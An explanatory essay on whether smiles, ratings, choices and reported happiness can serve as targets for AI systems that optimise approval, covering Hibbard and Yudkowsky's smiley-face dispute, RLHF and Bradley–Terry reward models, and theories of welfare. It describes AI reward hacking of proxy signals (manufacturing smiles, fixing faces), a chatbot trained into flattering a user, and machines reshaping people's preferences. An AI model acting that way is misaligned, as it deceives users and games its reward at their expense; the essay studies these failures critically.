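# Can stated happiness and revealed preferences be trusted as targets for AI systems that optimise human approval?

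## What it means to trust approval as a target

Developers train many AI systems on signs that people are pleased, such as which answer they pick, whether they press the thumbs-up, and what they write in surveys about how they feel. The practice rests on the assumption that a system that gets more of these signs also does people more good. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal to build a very powerful machine on that assumption, and his proposal started a dispute.

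### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a hundred years and asked how to make them safe. He doubted that laws like Isaac Asimov's for fictional robots would work, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He reasoned that learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so designers should choose values that amount to unconditional love of all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more complex machines as the source of their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when unhappy.

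Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He wanted the machines to predict future happiness as well as present happiness, and to give weight to health and wealth. He also warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average human happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the problem was more fundamental. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered his argument that a reward for happy expressions would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imagined happiness drug, or by a vast number of tiny manufactured mannequins. Yudkowsky added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace humans with mannequins. By 2006, in a draft book chapter, he was asking instead whether a superintelligence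 with Hibbard's reward would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than any person, and that such a system "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. His web page *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls the objection contradictory because it supposes a machine that is clever enough to control a galaxy but can't tell a drawing from a face. Hibbard had already dropped the fixed recogniser in his 2004 design. In that design, one set of processes keeps learning what human happiness looks like and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it recognises. Another set learns how to behave and is rewarded when the first set recognises happiness.

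In the first of two replies under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the failure looks stupid only to someone who judges it by the designer's goal. The machine is its code, so it does not review that code from outside and reject it for doing the wrong thing. Correction would also come too late. While the machine is weak, it makes no molecular smiley faces, so it is never trained not to count them. Once it is strong enough to make them, a few frowning humans count for little against trillions of smileys.

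In his second reply, on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. Comparing pixels is enough to tell two pictures apart, but sorting them into "counts" and "does not count" requires a boundary, and many boundaries fit the same examples. Suppose a machine is trained on three human smiles marked as positive and on dogs, cats and boats marked as negative, and later encounters its first molecular smiley. A rule that accepts the smiley and a rule that rejects it can both fit every training example. More computing power does not help the machine choose between them, because the pictures do not contain the designer's intention. Yudkowsky thought the two-layer design had the same problem, with tiny speakers that chirp "Good job!" in place of tiny faces.

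The same message quotes further repairs from Hibbard. The system could score every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing miserable people. It could also weight unhappiness above happiness, or model what makes each person happy in the long run. These are sensible ways to decide whose happiness to count and how to add it up, but they don't address Yudkowsky's complaint, which is about how a machine comes to identify happiness in the first place.

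A later essay by Yudkowsky, *Magical Categories* (2008), adds a step that Hibbard's reply does not answer. Suppose Hibbard taught a machine the exact concept of a human smile, excluding drawings and mannequins. A weak machine could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could obtain them by fixing people's faces in place. Recognising smiles perfectly would not prevent this, because smiles are only a sign of what people want more of. The argument shows that a machine could identify smiles accurately and still be unsafe when maximising them. It is a thought experiment about a machine with one reward, enormous power and no other restraint, and it does not show that ordinary training produces such a machine.

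In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least in text, and in a form that people could read and check. He took this as evidence that specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested, because developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that its argument was about what a superintelligence would have to want or value, and had never been about what it could predict or understand.

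Barnett's evidence counts against one reading of the smiley-face story, on which a machine cannot learn what people count as happiness. It doesn't settle what the training rewards. Human raters would score a chatbot highly for denying that molecular smileys are a form of happiness, and it would give that answer whether its training had instilled some concern for people or only a knack for high ratings. His point also suggests that developers could base the reward on a model's judgement of what is good for a person, rather than on the person's facial expression. But that judgement is also only a sign of what is good for the person, so developers would still have to establish whether it can be trusted.

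### Indicators, targets and welfare

An indicator of welfare is a sign that tends to accompany it and so gives evidence of it. A target is the quantity a system is built to maximise. Smiles are ordinarily an indicator of welfare, but Hibbard's proposal uses them as a target.

Yudkowsky's two early examples go wrong in different ways. In the mannequin example, nobody is happy. In the drug example, people may feel wonderful, and whether their lives go well depends on what a good life is. The dispute therefore mixes three questions that need separate answers: whether the sign is itself part of welfare, whether it is evidence of welfare in ordinary conditions if it is not, and whether it remains good evidence once a capable system starts maximising it. A smile between friends may be fair evidence of pleasure, though how fair is a question for experiments on what faces show. It may still be a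 terrible thing to maximise, because hard maximisation of an imperfect sign selects cases in which the sign overestimates what it is meant to measure.

Whether a sign is part of welfare depends on what welfare is. "Welfare", like "well-being", means what is good for a person in itself, rather than what is useful to them or good for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families.

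Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In its full form, it adds that pleasure is good for a person only because it is pleasant.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled only if what the person wants actually happens, so believing that it has happened is not enough. Versions differ over whether to count the desires a person has now, those that matter across their whole life, or those they would still have if fully informed.

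Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not only because they give pleasure or because the person wants them. The list may also include pleasure and running one's own life.

Four kinds of signal are common candidates for a target. A choice is something a person does, such as clicking, buying or coming back the next day. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from choices, whereas a stated preference is a ranking the person gives when asked. A rating is a favourable or unfavourable verdict on what a system has produced, and "approval" means a favourable rating. Reported happiness is a person's answer to a question about how they feel or how satisfied they are with their life. An expression is a smile, a frown or a tone of voice.

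None of these signals is, strictly speaking, part of welfare on any of the three families of theory. For a desire theorist, a choice is evidence of what someone wants, but their welfare depends on getting it. For a hedonist, a report is evidence of a feeling. An objective-list theorist can accept that the report is perfectly accurate and still say that it covers one item on the list. The nearest exception is the view that welfare is satisfaction with one's life. On that view, the attitude behind a survey answer is part of welfare, though the number given is only a record of it. Whether these signals can be trusted as targets therefore depends mostly on how good they are as evidence of welfare and on what happens when a system maximises them.

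### How approval becomes a training signal

*Learning via social awareness* (2018) describes how researchers used viewers' facial expressions to improve a generative model that draws sketches, and presents this as a way to get human feedback without asking anyone to do extra work. A standard method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

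Optimising for approval starts with paired comparisons, in which a chatbot produces two answers to the same prompt and a judge marks the better one. The judge may be a hired annotator or an expert, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the labels can also come from another AI system or from an automatic check of the task. It explains that pairs are used because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily and reliably than they can score each one.

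Next comes the reward model, which predicts those verdicts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and fit a small extra layer to it, so that it puts out a single number r for each answer. They link the numbers to the verdicts with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes out in full:

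P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point gap gives 88%. To fit the scores, engineers penalise the reward model for each verdict by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that verdict. The penalty is 0.31 if the response the judges preferred had scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it had scored one point lower, so over many thousands of comparisons the scores move towards whatever the judges tended to pick.

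Last, the developers train the chatbot against the score. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* states the objective as maximising the expected score of the answers minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. When β is small, small differences in score can therefore have large effects on what the chatbot says.

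The formula uses only which answer won. A judge may have preferred an answer because it was true, because it was longer, or because it was nice to read, and the data records all of these the same way. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes no predictions. Two answers that would both harm the asker can therefore have the same scores as two that would both help. This is one reason to take seriously the description of a reward model in *From Approximation to Emergence* as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. A 73% preference may come from judges who all lean mildly the same way or from a firm majority and a firm minority, and a single score doesn't show which. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a single score cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

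### A quarrel with a friend

Suppose that a friend pulls out of a shared holiday a week before the departure. The other person, annoyed, tells the rest of their circle that she is unreliable, and she stops answering messages. Late that evening this person describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether they were in the right. The flattering reply is that they were, that she let them down and that they owe her nothing. The frank reply is that the annoyance was fair, that telling everyone else was not, and that an apology for that part might mend things. (Agreement is not always flattery. Had the asker done nothing wrong, the frank reply would be to say so, and a chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel can be frank and mistaken.)

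Suppose judges prefer the flattering reply to the frank one 73 times in 100. The reward model will score it about one point higher. If the starting chatbot was equally likely to give either reply, the exact solution with β set to 1 flatters 73% of the time, which matches the judges. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise to exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost never gives the frank reply, even though more than a quarter of the judges preferred it.

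Those verdicts come from one evening. Other signals, and later dates, would give a different record.

| Signal | That night | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether the asker goes on chatting, closes the window, or writes to the friend | Whether the asker has brought other quarrels to the chatbot, and whether the two friends have met |
| Rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, probably kinder to the flattering reply | Nothing, unless someone asks again; then a verdict made with knowledge of how things turned out |
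| Reported happiness | Relief after the flattering reply, perhaps a sting after the frank one | Satisfaction with life in general, on which the quarrel is one influence among dozens |
| Expression | A smile or a wince at the screen | Whatever the face shows at that moment, with no clear link to the reply |

The entries for that night are easy to collect and to connect to the reply. The later entries give more information about how things went, but it is much harder to tell what the reply contributed to them, and nobody observes how the month would have gone after the other answer.

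The later record could also look good despite a loss. Suppose the asker accepts the flattering reply, never writes to the friend, and a month later feels fine and would still give the chatbot a thumbs-up. A hedonist who trusts these signals will find little harm beyond the loss of any pleasure the friendship would still have brought. A desire theorist will ask whether the asker wanted the friend back, that night or after some thought. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good will say that the asker is worse off and that no survey answer could show otherwise.

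## The case for following people's choices

Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, and much AI research has adopted the practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that many recommender-system researchers assume the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

People defend following people's choices on three grounds. Some hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Others hold that choices are the best evidence of welfare, whatever welfare is. Still others think it is disrespectful or dangerous to override people's choices, even bad ones. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the other two.

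### Welfare as getting what one wants

The philosopher Chris Heathwood surveys the arguments for desire theory in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). In the simplest version, every fulfilled desire benefits the person, and stronger desires bring greater benefits. Theorists differ over how to evaluate a whole life. Summative theories add up all the fulfilments and frustrations in a life, while global theories rank lives by how much the person wants to lead them. The two methods can rank lives differently, because a person may prefer a life in which fewer of their desires are fulfilled.

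One argument for desire theory starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's claim that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will, and desire theory explains why.

The theory can also explain the appeal of its rivals. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which may be why they look like goods for everybody. Heathwood argues that if we imagine a strange person with no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge do that person no good as that they do. Similarly, someone who knows pleasure well but wants other things more seems better off with those other things.

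The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises an objection that goes back to Aristotle: people want to write a great novel because they think it would be good, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. If that is right, desire theory has the explanation backwards. But the objection is weaker against the practice of following people's choices. If people want things because they judge them to be good, their wants are still evidence of what is good, provided that they judge well.

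Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the simple theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

Desire theorists have answered in several ways. Mark Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that require the person's own existence, which rules out the stranger's recovery. It also rules out a fan's wish that their team should win, though that wish does seem to matter to how the fan's life goes. Heathwood suggests counting only what enters or affects the person's experience, so Parfit gains only if he hears the good news. But this implies that a secret affair does a betrayed spouse no harm as long as the spouse never finds out and nothing else in their life changes. A few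 philosophers simply accept that the unknown recovery benefits Parfit. All of these answers have drawbacks, and the case matters in practice for a system that learns from behaviour, because a person may never act on a strong wish and may feel no different when it is fulfilled.

In Parfit's second case, a drug gives no pleasure but causes an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, and the supply never runs out. A summative theory implies that the addict benefits, since each day brings a powerful desire and its immediate fulfilment. Heathwood replies by distinguishing between being disposed to pursue something and finding it truly appealing. The addict reaches for the drug each morning but doesn't find it appealing, so if only appealing things count, the daily doses add nothing to the addict's welfare. The psychologist Kent Berridge draws a similar distinction between "wanting"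 and "liking", and thinks it helps to explain addiction.

The reply saves the theory but makes the usual data less useful as evidence of what people prefer. A log of clicks and purchases records what people are disposed to do, not what appeals to them, so it cannot distinguish an addict from an enthusiast when both come back every day. Experiments, including those on social media, are needed to show how often disposition and appeal differ outside addiction.

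### Choices as evidence

A person can reject desire theory and still use people's choices to judge their welfare. Early in the twentieth century, the economist A.C. Pigou held that welfare consists in states of consciousness, and he used what people would pay as an indirect measure of those states. According to Heathwood, later economists dropped that view and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

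Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think this last step was mistaken and unnecessary. People sometimes prefer things for reasons unrelated to their own interests, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them, so welfare can't be the same thing as the satisfaction of preferences. But economists only need preferences to be evidence of welfare, and Hausman and McPherson argue that they are reliable evidence provided that people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. The view is attractive because economists can apply it without first settling the philosophical question of what welfare is. Most adults know far more about their own work, health and friends than any official or engineer does, and they have to live with the results of their choices.

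Suppose a thirsty woman picks up one of two glasses of water and drinks, not knowing that her glass is poisoned. An observer who knows about the poison but not about her beliefs might conclude that she preferred to die, while one who knows she thought both glasses held plain water will conclude that she was thirsty. Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, so nobody can infer preferences from choices alone.

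Desire theorists can account for the case of the poisoned glass. Heathwood discusses a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he is allergic to it. Heathwood says eating it is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because it frustrates many later desires. Drinking is likewise bad for the woman overall, because her thirst is trivial beside her desire to go on living. (Informed-desire theorists ask instead what she would want if she knew about the poison.) But her choice was poor evidence of what she wanted, and an observer couldn't have known that from the choice alone.

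Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A player in a game cares which move the opponent makes, but only the opponent can make it. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may care a great deal whether the friend forgives them, but none of their own choices will directly show how they rank being forgiven against not being forgiven.

A further difficulty is that people can do what they think they ought to do while expecting to be worse off for it, which the economist Amartya Sen, writing in 1977, called acting from commitment. He complained that economists use "preference" both for whatever a person chooses and for whatever makes that person better off. Hausman disagrees, arguing that economists have one concept, a ranking of alternatives by everything the person thinks relevant, including moral commitments. But he agrees that people can prefer something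 that doesn't benefit them. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate and is rightly convinced that it will make no difference to her interests.

Including duty and loyalty in a preference ranking makes it better at predicting choices but worse at measuring what is good for the chooser. Henry Sidgwick proposed to count only what a person desires for themselves. Heathwood thinks that excludes too much, since devoted parents do seem to gain when their children flourish. He prefers to ask whether the outcome appeals to the person, so that doing one's duty benefits someone who cares about the cause but not someone who does it grudgingly. He also argues that a summative theory allows for self-sacrifice, because the outcome a person most wants may satisfy their own desires less, in total, than another they could have brought about.

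Hausman and McPherson's first condition excludes such cases, but a record of choices rarely shows the motive, so somebody has to judge when the condition holds. Alexander Sarch (2015) objects that their defence is incomplete because nobody has yet shown that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. The evidential view could still be right, but Sarch wants its defenders to prove it. That seems fair, and they would have to prove it separately for each kind of choice, because a shopper buying the same bread for the tenth time is in a better position to judge than a patient choosing between two unfamiliar operations.

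### Leaving people to choose

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against overriding people's choices in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. Part of his case was that outsiders who interfere in someone's private life are likely to interfere wrongly. The argument does not depend on any theory of welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, a person could believe that only poetry and philosophy make a life go well and still oppose forcing them on anyone.

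The economist John Harsanyi went further with what he called "preference autonomy". In deciding what is good or bad for an individual, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Read literally, this is a claim about what is good for people, so it is only as plausible as desire theory. It also expresses a worry about authority that doesn't depend on the theory. Anyone who claims to know people's good better than they do may be mistaken or self-serving, and the people they make that claim about have no standard left to appeal to. The worry is greater when a single AI system spreads one company's view of the good life to hundreds of millions of users.

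Respecting a choice requires letting the person make it, but not building a system that gets people to make it as often as possible, as a developer does by training a model to maximise clicks. A system can leave every decision to its user without treating each click as a success.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed a version of the position for AI that avoids some of these problems. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

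In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behaviour" broadly to cover choices, requests, commands, permissions, inaction and the things people have built. He uses "preferences" to mean rankings of whole futures, including their risks, so a machine can learn very little from a single click.

Researchers formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both aim for the outcome that scores highest on the human's payoff function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts with probabilities over the functions the human might have and revises them as the human acts. One result is that a robot uncertain about what the human wants never expects to do worse by letting the human switch it off, because the human's reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something unwelcome.

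Hibbard's machine was to maximise smiles. In Russell's design, a machine would treat a smile as evidence of what people prefer. It would gain nothing by manufacturing smiles, because those smiles would no longer be evidence of the same thing, but this holds only if the machine interprets the evidence correctly. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a mistake that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumes perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. He also warns that a machine might slowly change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

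### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

The standard way to allow for mistakes is to suppose that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the usual formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

U(a) is the value the person expects from option a, and β measures how reliably they choose the more valuable option. (This β is unrelated to the one that weights the penalty in chatbot training.) The probability of choosing an option is its exp(β × U) divided by the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to fit reward models.

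The judges preferred the flattering reply to the frank one 73 times in 100. If they value flattery at 1 and frankness at 0, and β is 1, the model predicts 73%, as before. It predicts the same figure if they value frankness at 1 and flattery at 0, and β is −1, which means they tend to pick what they value less. Flattery then has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and frankness a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the predicted share for flattery is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Even a million more verdicts in the same proportion would not show whether the judges want flattery and pursue it fairly well or want frankness and pursue it badly.

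Developers rule out the second account by assuming that β is positive. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the actions. Any reward function is compatible with those actions, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces the same actions regardless. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person behaves, so watching for longer cannot help. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer is also behaviour.

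Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a planner and a reward function into their opposites takes only a short extra instruction, so the explanation that someone wants the reverse and pursues it backwards is about as simple as the true one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only aim at every moment is to do what they are doing. A realistic explanation is long because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

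The result about opposites holds for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann use arguments of this kind to support the conjecture that the realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it.

They don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People constantly infer each other's aims and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to get it. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and a machine needs some too. Hausman and McPherson's two conditions are normative assumptions because they specify in advance when to take a choice at face value.

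Assuming that people make only random errors is not enough, because their errors are often systematic, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress. For example, the wording of a question sways people's choices, and people give losses more weight than equal gains. If judges reliably fall for agreeable answers, a model that allows only for random error will wrongly record this as a preference.

### When choosing changes what is chosen

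Even a perfectly informed and rational person's choices can mislead someone who decides on their behalf. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, calls this the Non-Comparability Problem.

They illustrate this with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Norma can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. Privately, she wishes somebody else would make the decision and give her all the money. A planner who studied her choices would impose the equal split and leave her worse off than she could have been. Letting her hand the decision to a third party who is certain to give her everything wouldn't help either. She would feel responsible for that too, so she would keep the decision and split the money.

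Norma's utility U(X, x) depends on the set of options X as well as on the option x that she takes. Her choices show which x is best for her given X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the set changes the utility of every option in the set equally, so her choices stay the same, but it can change which set she is better off facing. Suppose that, with both options open, the equal split is worth 5 to Norma and taking everything is worth 2, because of the guilt. She would behave the same way whether being handed everything, with no say in the matter, was worth 10 to her or only 1.

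Bernheim and colleagues looked for the effect in an online experiment. Participants divided money with a partner in some tasks, and in others a computer chose the division. The researchers asked participants what they expected to feel under each option, then used their choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them. By that measure, participants gained more from a given division when the computer picked it without revealing the alternative than when they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Choices therefore overstated the benefit of being assigned the fairer division instead of the less equal one, sometimes so much that people would have gained more from being assigned the less equal one.

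The method relies on people's forecasts of their own feelings, and it leaves out anything they never learn about, such as the recovery of Parfit's stranger. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on the method. It applies to any AI system that acts for its users, because such a system is in the planner's position. Knowing what a user would pick from a menu isn't enough to know what they would like to find already done. The effect can also be a reason to let people choose. When the same researchers surveyed people about measures such as regular reminders to deal with important decisions, respondents expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary.

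### What following choices implies for the quarrel

A system that only maximises the chance that people choose its reply will tell someone who asks about a disagreement with a friend that they were right and the friend was wrong. Those who defend following people's choices may have no reason to want this.

For a desire theorist, what matters is what the asker wants for its own sake, and how much. Hearing "you were in the right" satisfies a wish that may be gone by morning. If the asker also wants to keep the friend, and wants that more, the flattering reply is bad for them overall, much as the pie is bad for the man with the allergy. If they really are done with the friendship and want only comfort, the theorist does not object to comforting them.

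On the evidential view, the asker's thumbs-up is weak evidence. They care about their own interests, so the first condition holds well enough. But they are angry, it is late, and they asked because they did not know the answer, so they are a poor judge of the reply. Their decision about the friendship, made the next day with a fair picture of what happened, would deserve far more weight.

Mill's argument protects the asker's freedom to decide whether to write to her. The frank reply leaves that freedom intact, while the flattering reply interferes with it by leading the asker to decide on a false belief, as the woman did when she chose her glass. Russell's machine, which is uncertain about what the asker wants, might well begin by asking whether they hope to stay friends with her. If the asker hears the frank reply and still decides not to write, anyone who believes in following people's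 choices will want the chatbot to accept that decision.

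## The case for following how people say they feel

Researchers can ask people about their welfare instead of inferring it from what they do. People can describe things they never get to choose, such as how it feels when a friend forgives them. Norma, who always splits the money, could tell a survey that she would have liked someone else to give her all of it. In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) welcome economists' growing use of such answers, but warn that the findings are hard to interpret without clear assumptions about what the answers measure.

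Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. A woman with a newborn might truthfully rate her life satisfaction 9 and her happiness yesterday 3. Anyone who wants to follow reports therefore has to decide what the reports should be about. Hedonists care about feelings as they happen, which can differ from what people remember feeling when asked about a past event. Other philosophers care most about a person's verdict on their life as a whole.

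How researchers interpret reported happiness can change a study's conclusion. Suppose an economist compares how unemployment and income affect reported happiness, and concludes that being out of work is as bad as losing $20,000. Benjamin and colleagues explain that this is a one-time cost if people's answers reflect how well their lives are going at the moment. If the answers reflect their whole lives, then under some simplifying assumptions it is a yearly cost, so the total is many times higher. Researchers have interpreted answers both ways, sometimes in the same data.

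### Feelings as they happen

One argument for hedonism is that agony is bad, first of all, because of how it feels. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) adds that it seems strange for something a person never experiences to affect how well their life goes. Hedonism also avoids some of the problems with desire theory. Under hedonism, Parfit gains nothing if a stranger he wants to recover does so without his hearing about it, and his addict gains nothing from satisfying a desire for a drug that gives no pleasure. Babies and dogs also have welfare on this view, since they can enjoy things and suffer.

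Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned this into a method. They distinguished "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from "experienced utility", how good or bad it feels. If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at time t, the experienced utility of a whole episode is

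U = ∫ u(t) dt

or the area under the curve of feeling. Two hours at 3 followed by an hour at −4 come to 2. The sum makes sense only if zero stands for a feeling that is neither good nor bad, and if an hour at 6 is worth exactly two hours at 3. It also assumes that the order of the hours makes no difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Bentham's method of adding up feelings has the strange consequence that some length of oyster life must be better. Some people accept this. Mill held instead that some pleasures are higher in quality, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure is worth as much as the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if reading Shakespeare is better without being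 more pleasant, then something other than pleasantness is good for people, and Mill has given up hedonism.

Recording moment-by-moment feelings also takes a lot of time. Kahneman and others proposed the Day Reconstruction Method in 2004 as a less demanding substitute for continuous measurement. People divide the previous day into episodes and say how they felt during each. This takes about 40 minutes, whereas a question about life satisfaction takes less than one. Most surveys therefore ask people to sum up their feelings from memory.

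### How memories differ from experiences

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, tested how well people remember pain. They asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful in those days. Afterwards the patients judged how much pain they had suffered in total. Those judgements closely followed the pain they had reported at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The examinations lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

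Suppose one patient has ten minutes of pain at level 6, and another has the same ten minutes followed by five more at level 2. The second patient's pain adds up to 70, against 60 for the first. But if people remember pain as roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, the second patient will remember a 4 and the first a 6.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested this in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated their final moments at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 in the other group. Although they had been through more discomfort, they remembered the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 against 4.9. They were also slightly more likely to return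 for another colonoscopy in later years.

If we add up how patients felt at each moment, the extra minutes, taken alone, made them worse off. The case for following memory is that a person may think for years about an examination that took less than an hour. Memories also guide later decisions, such as whether to return for another examination, which may find a cancer early. A hedonist can accept all of this by also counting later feelings, including the distress of remembering and the suffering that an early diagnosis prevents. On that view, though, a patient's memory matters for its effects, and it is still a poor measure of how much the examination hurt.

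The rating someone gives at the end of a chat is also a judgement from memory. If the same pattern holds for conversations, a developer who maximises such ratings will reward chatbots for a high point and a pleasant ending, even if the rest of the chat was tedious.

### Satisfaction with a whole life

The philosopher L.W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), argued that a theory of welfare should give authority to the person's own point of view on their life. On theories of this kind, a person's welfare is their satisfaction with their life as a whole, by their own standards. A poor and miserable artist may know that she would feel better as an accountant but still judge that painting is the best life for her. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, uses a case like this to show the theory's appeal, because it is puzzling to claim that she would be better off in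 a life she firmly judges to be worse.

Life satisfaction and feelings usually go together, but not always. The Happier Lives Institute cites research in which a high income affected people's life satisfaction more than their feelings. A government or company could therefore set different priorities depending on which it measured.

Sumner thought that a satisfied person is doing well only if the satisfaction is informed and their own. Satisfaction doesn't count if the person would lose it on learning the truth, for example about an unfaithful partner, or if it results from manipulation.

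Plant argues that a life-satisfaction theory is really a global desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole. His reason is that people can judge how their life is going only by comparing it with how they want it to go. He then raises two objections that apply to both theories.

Plant calls one of them "automaximisation". If a person's judgement settles how well their life is going, they can have a perfect life by judging that they do. Plant argues that Sumner's conditions don't prevent this, because a well-informed, unmanipulated person could still decide that their life is perfect because two is a prime number. He reports that he has decided, as a precaution, to judge his own life to be going as well as possible, since doing so takes so little effort.

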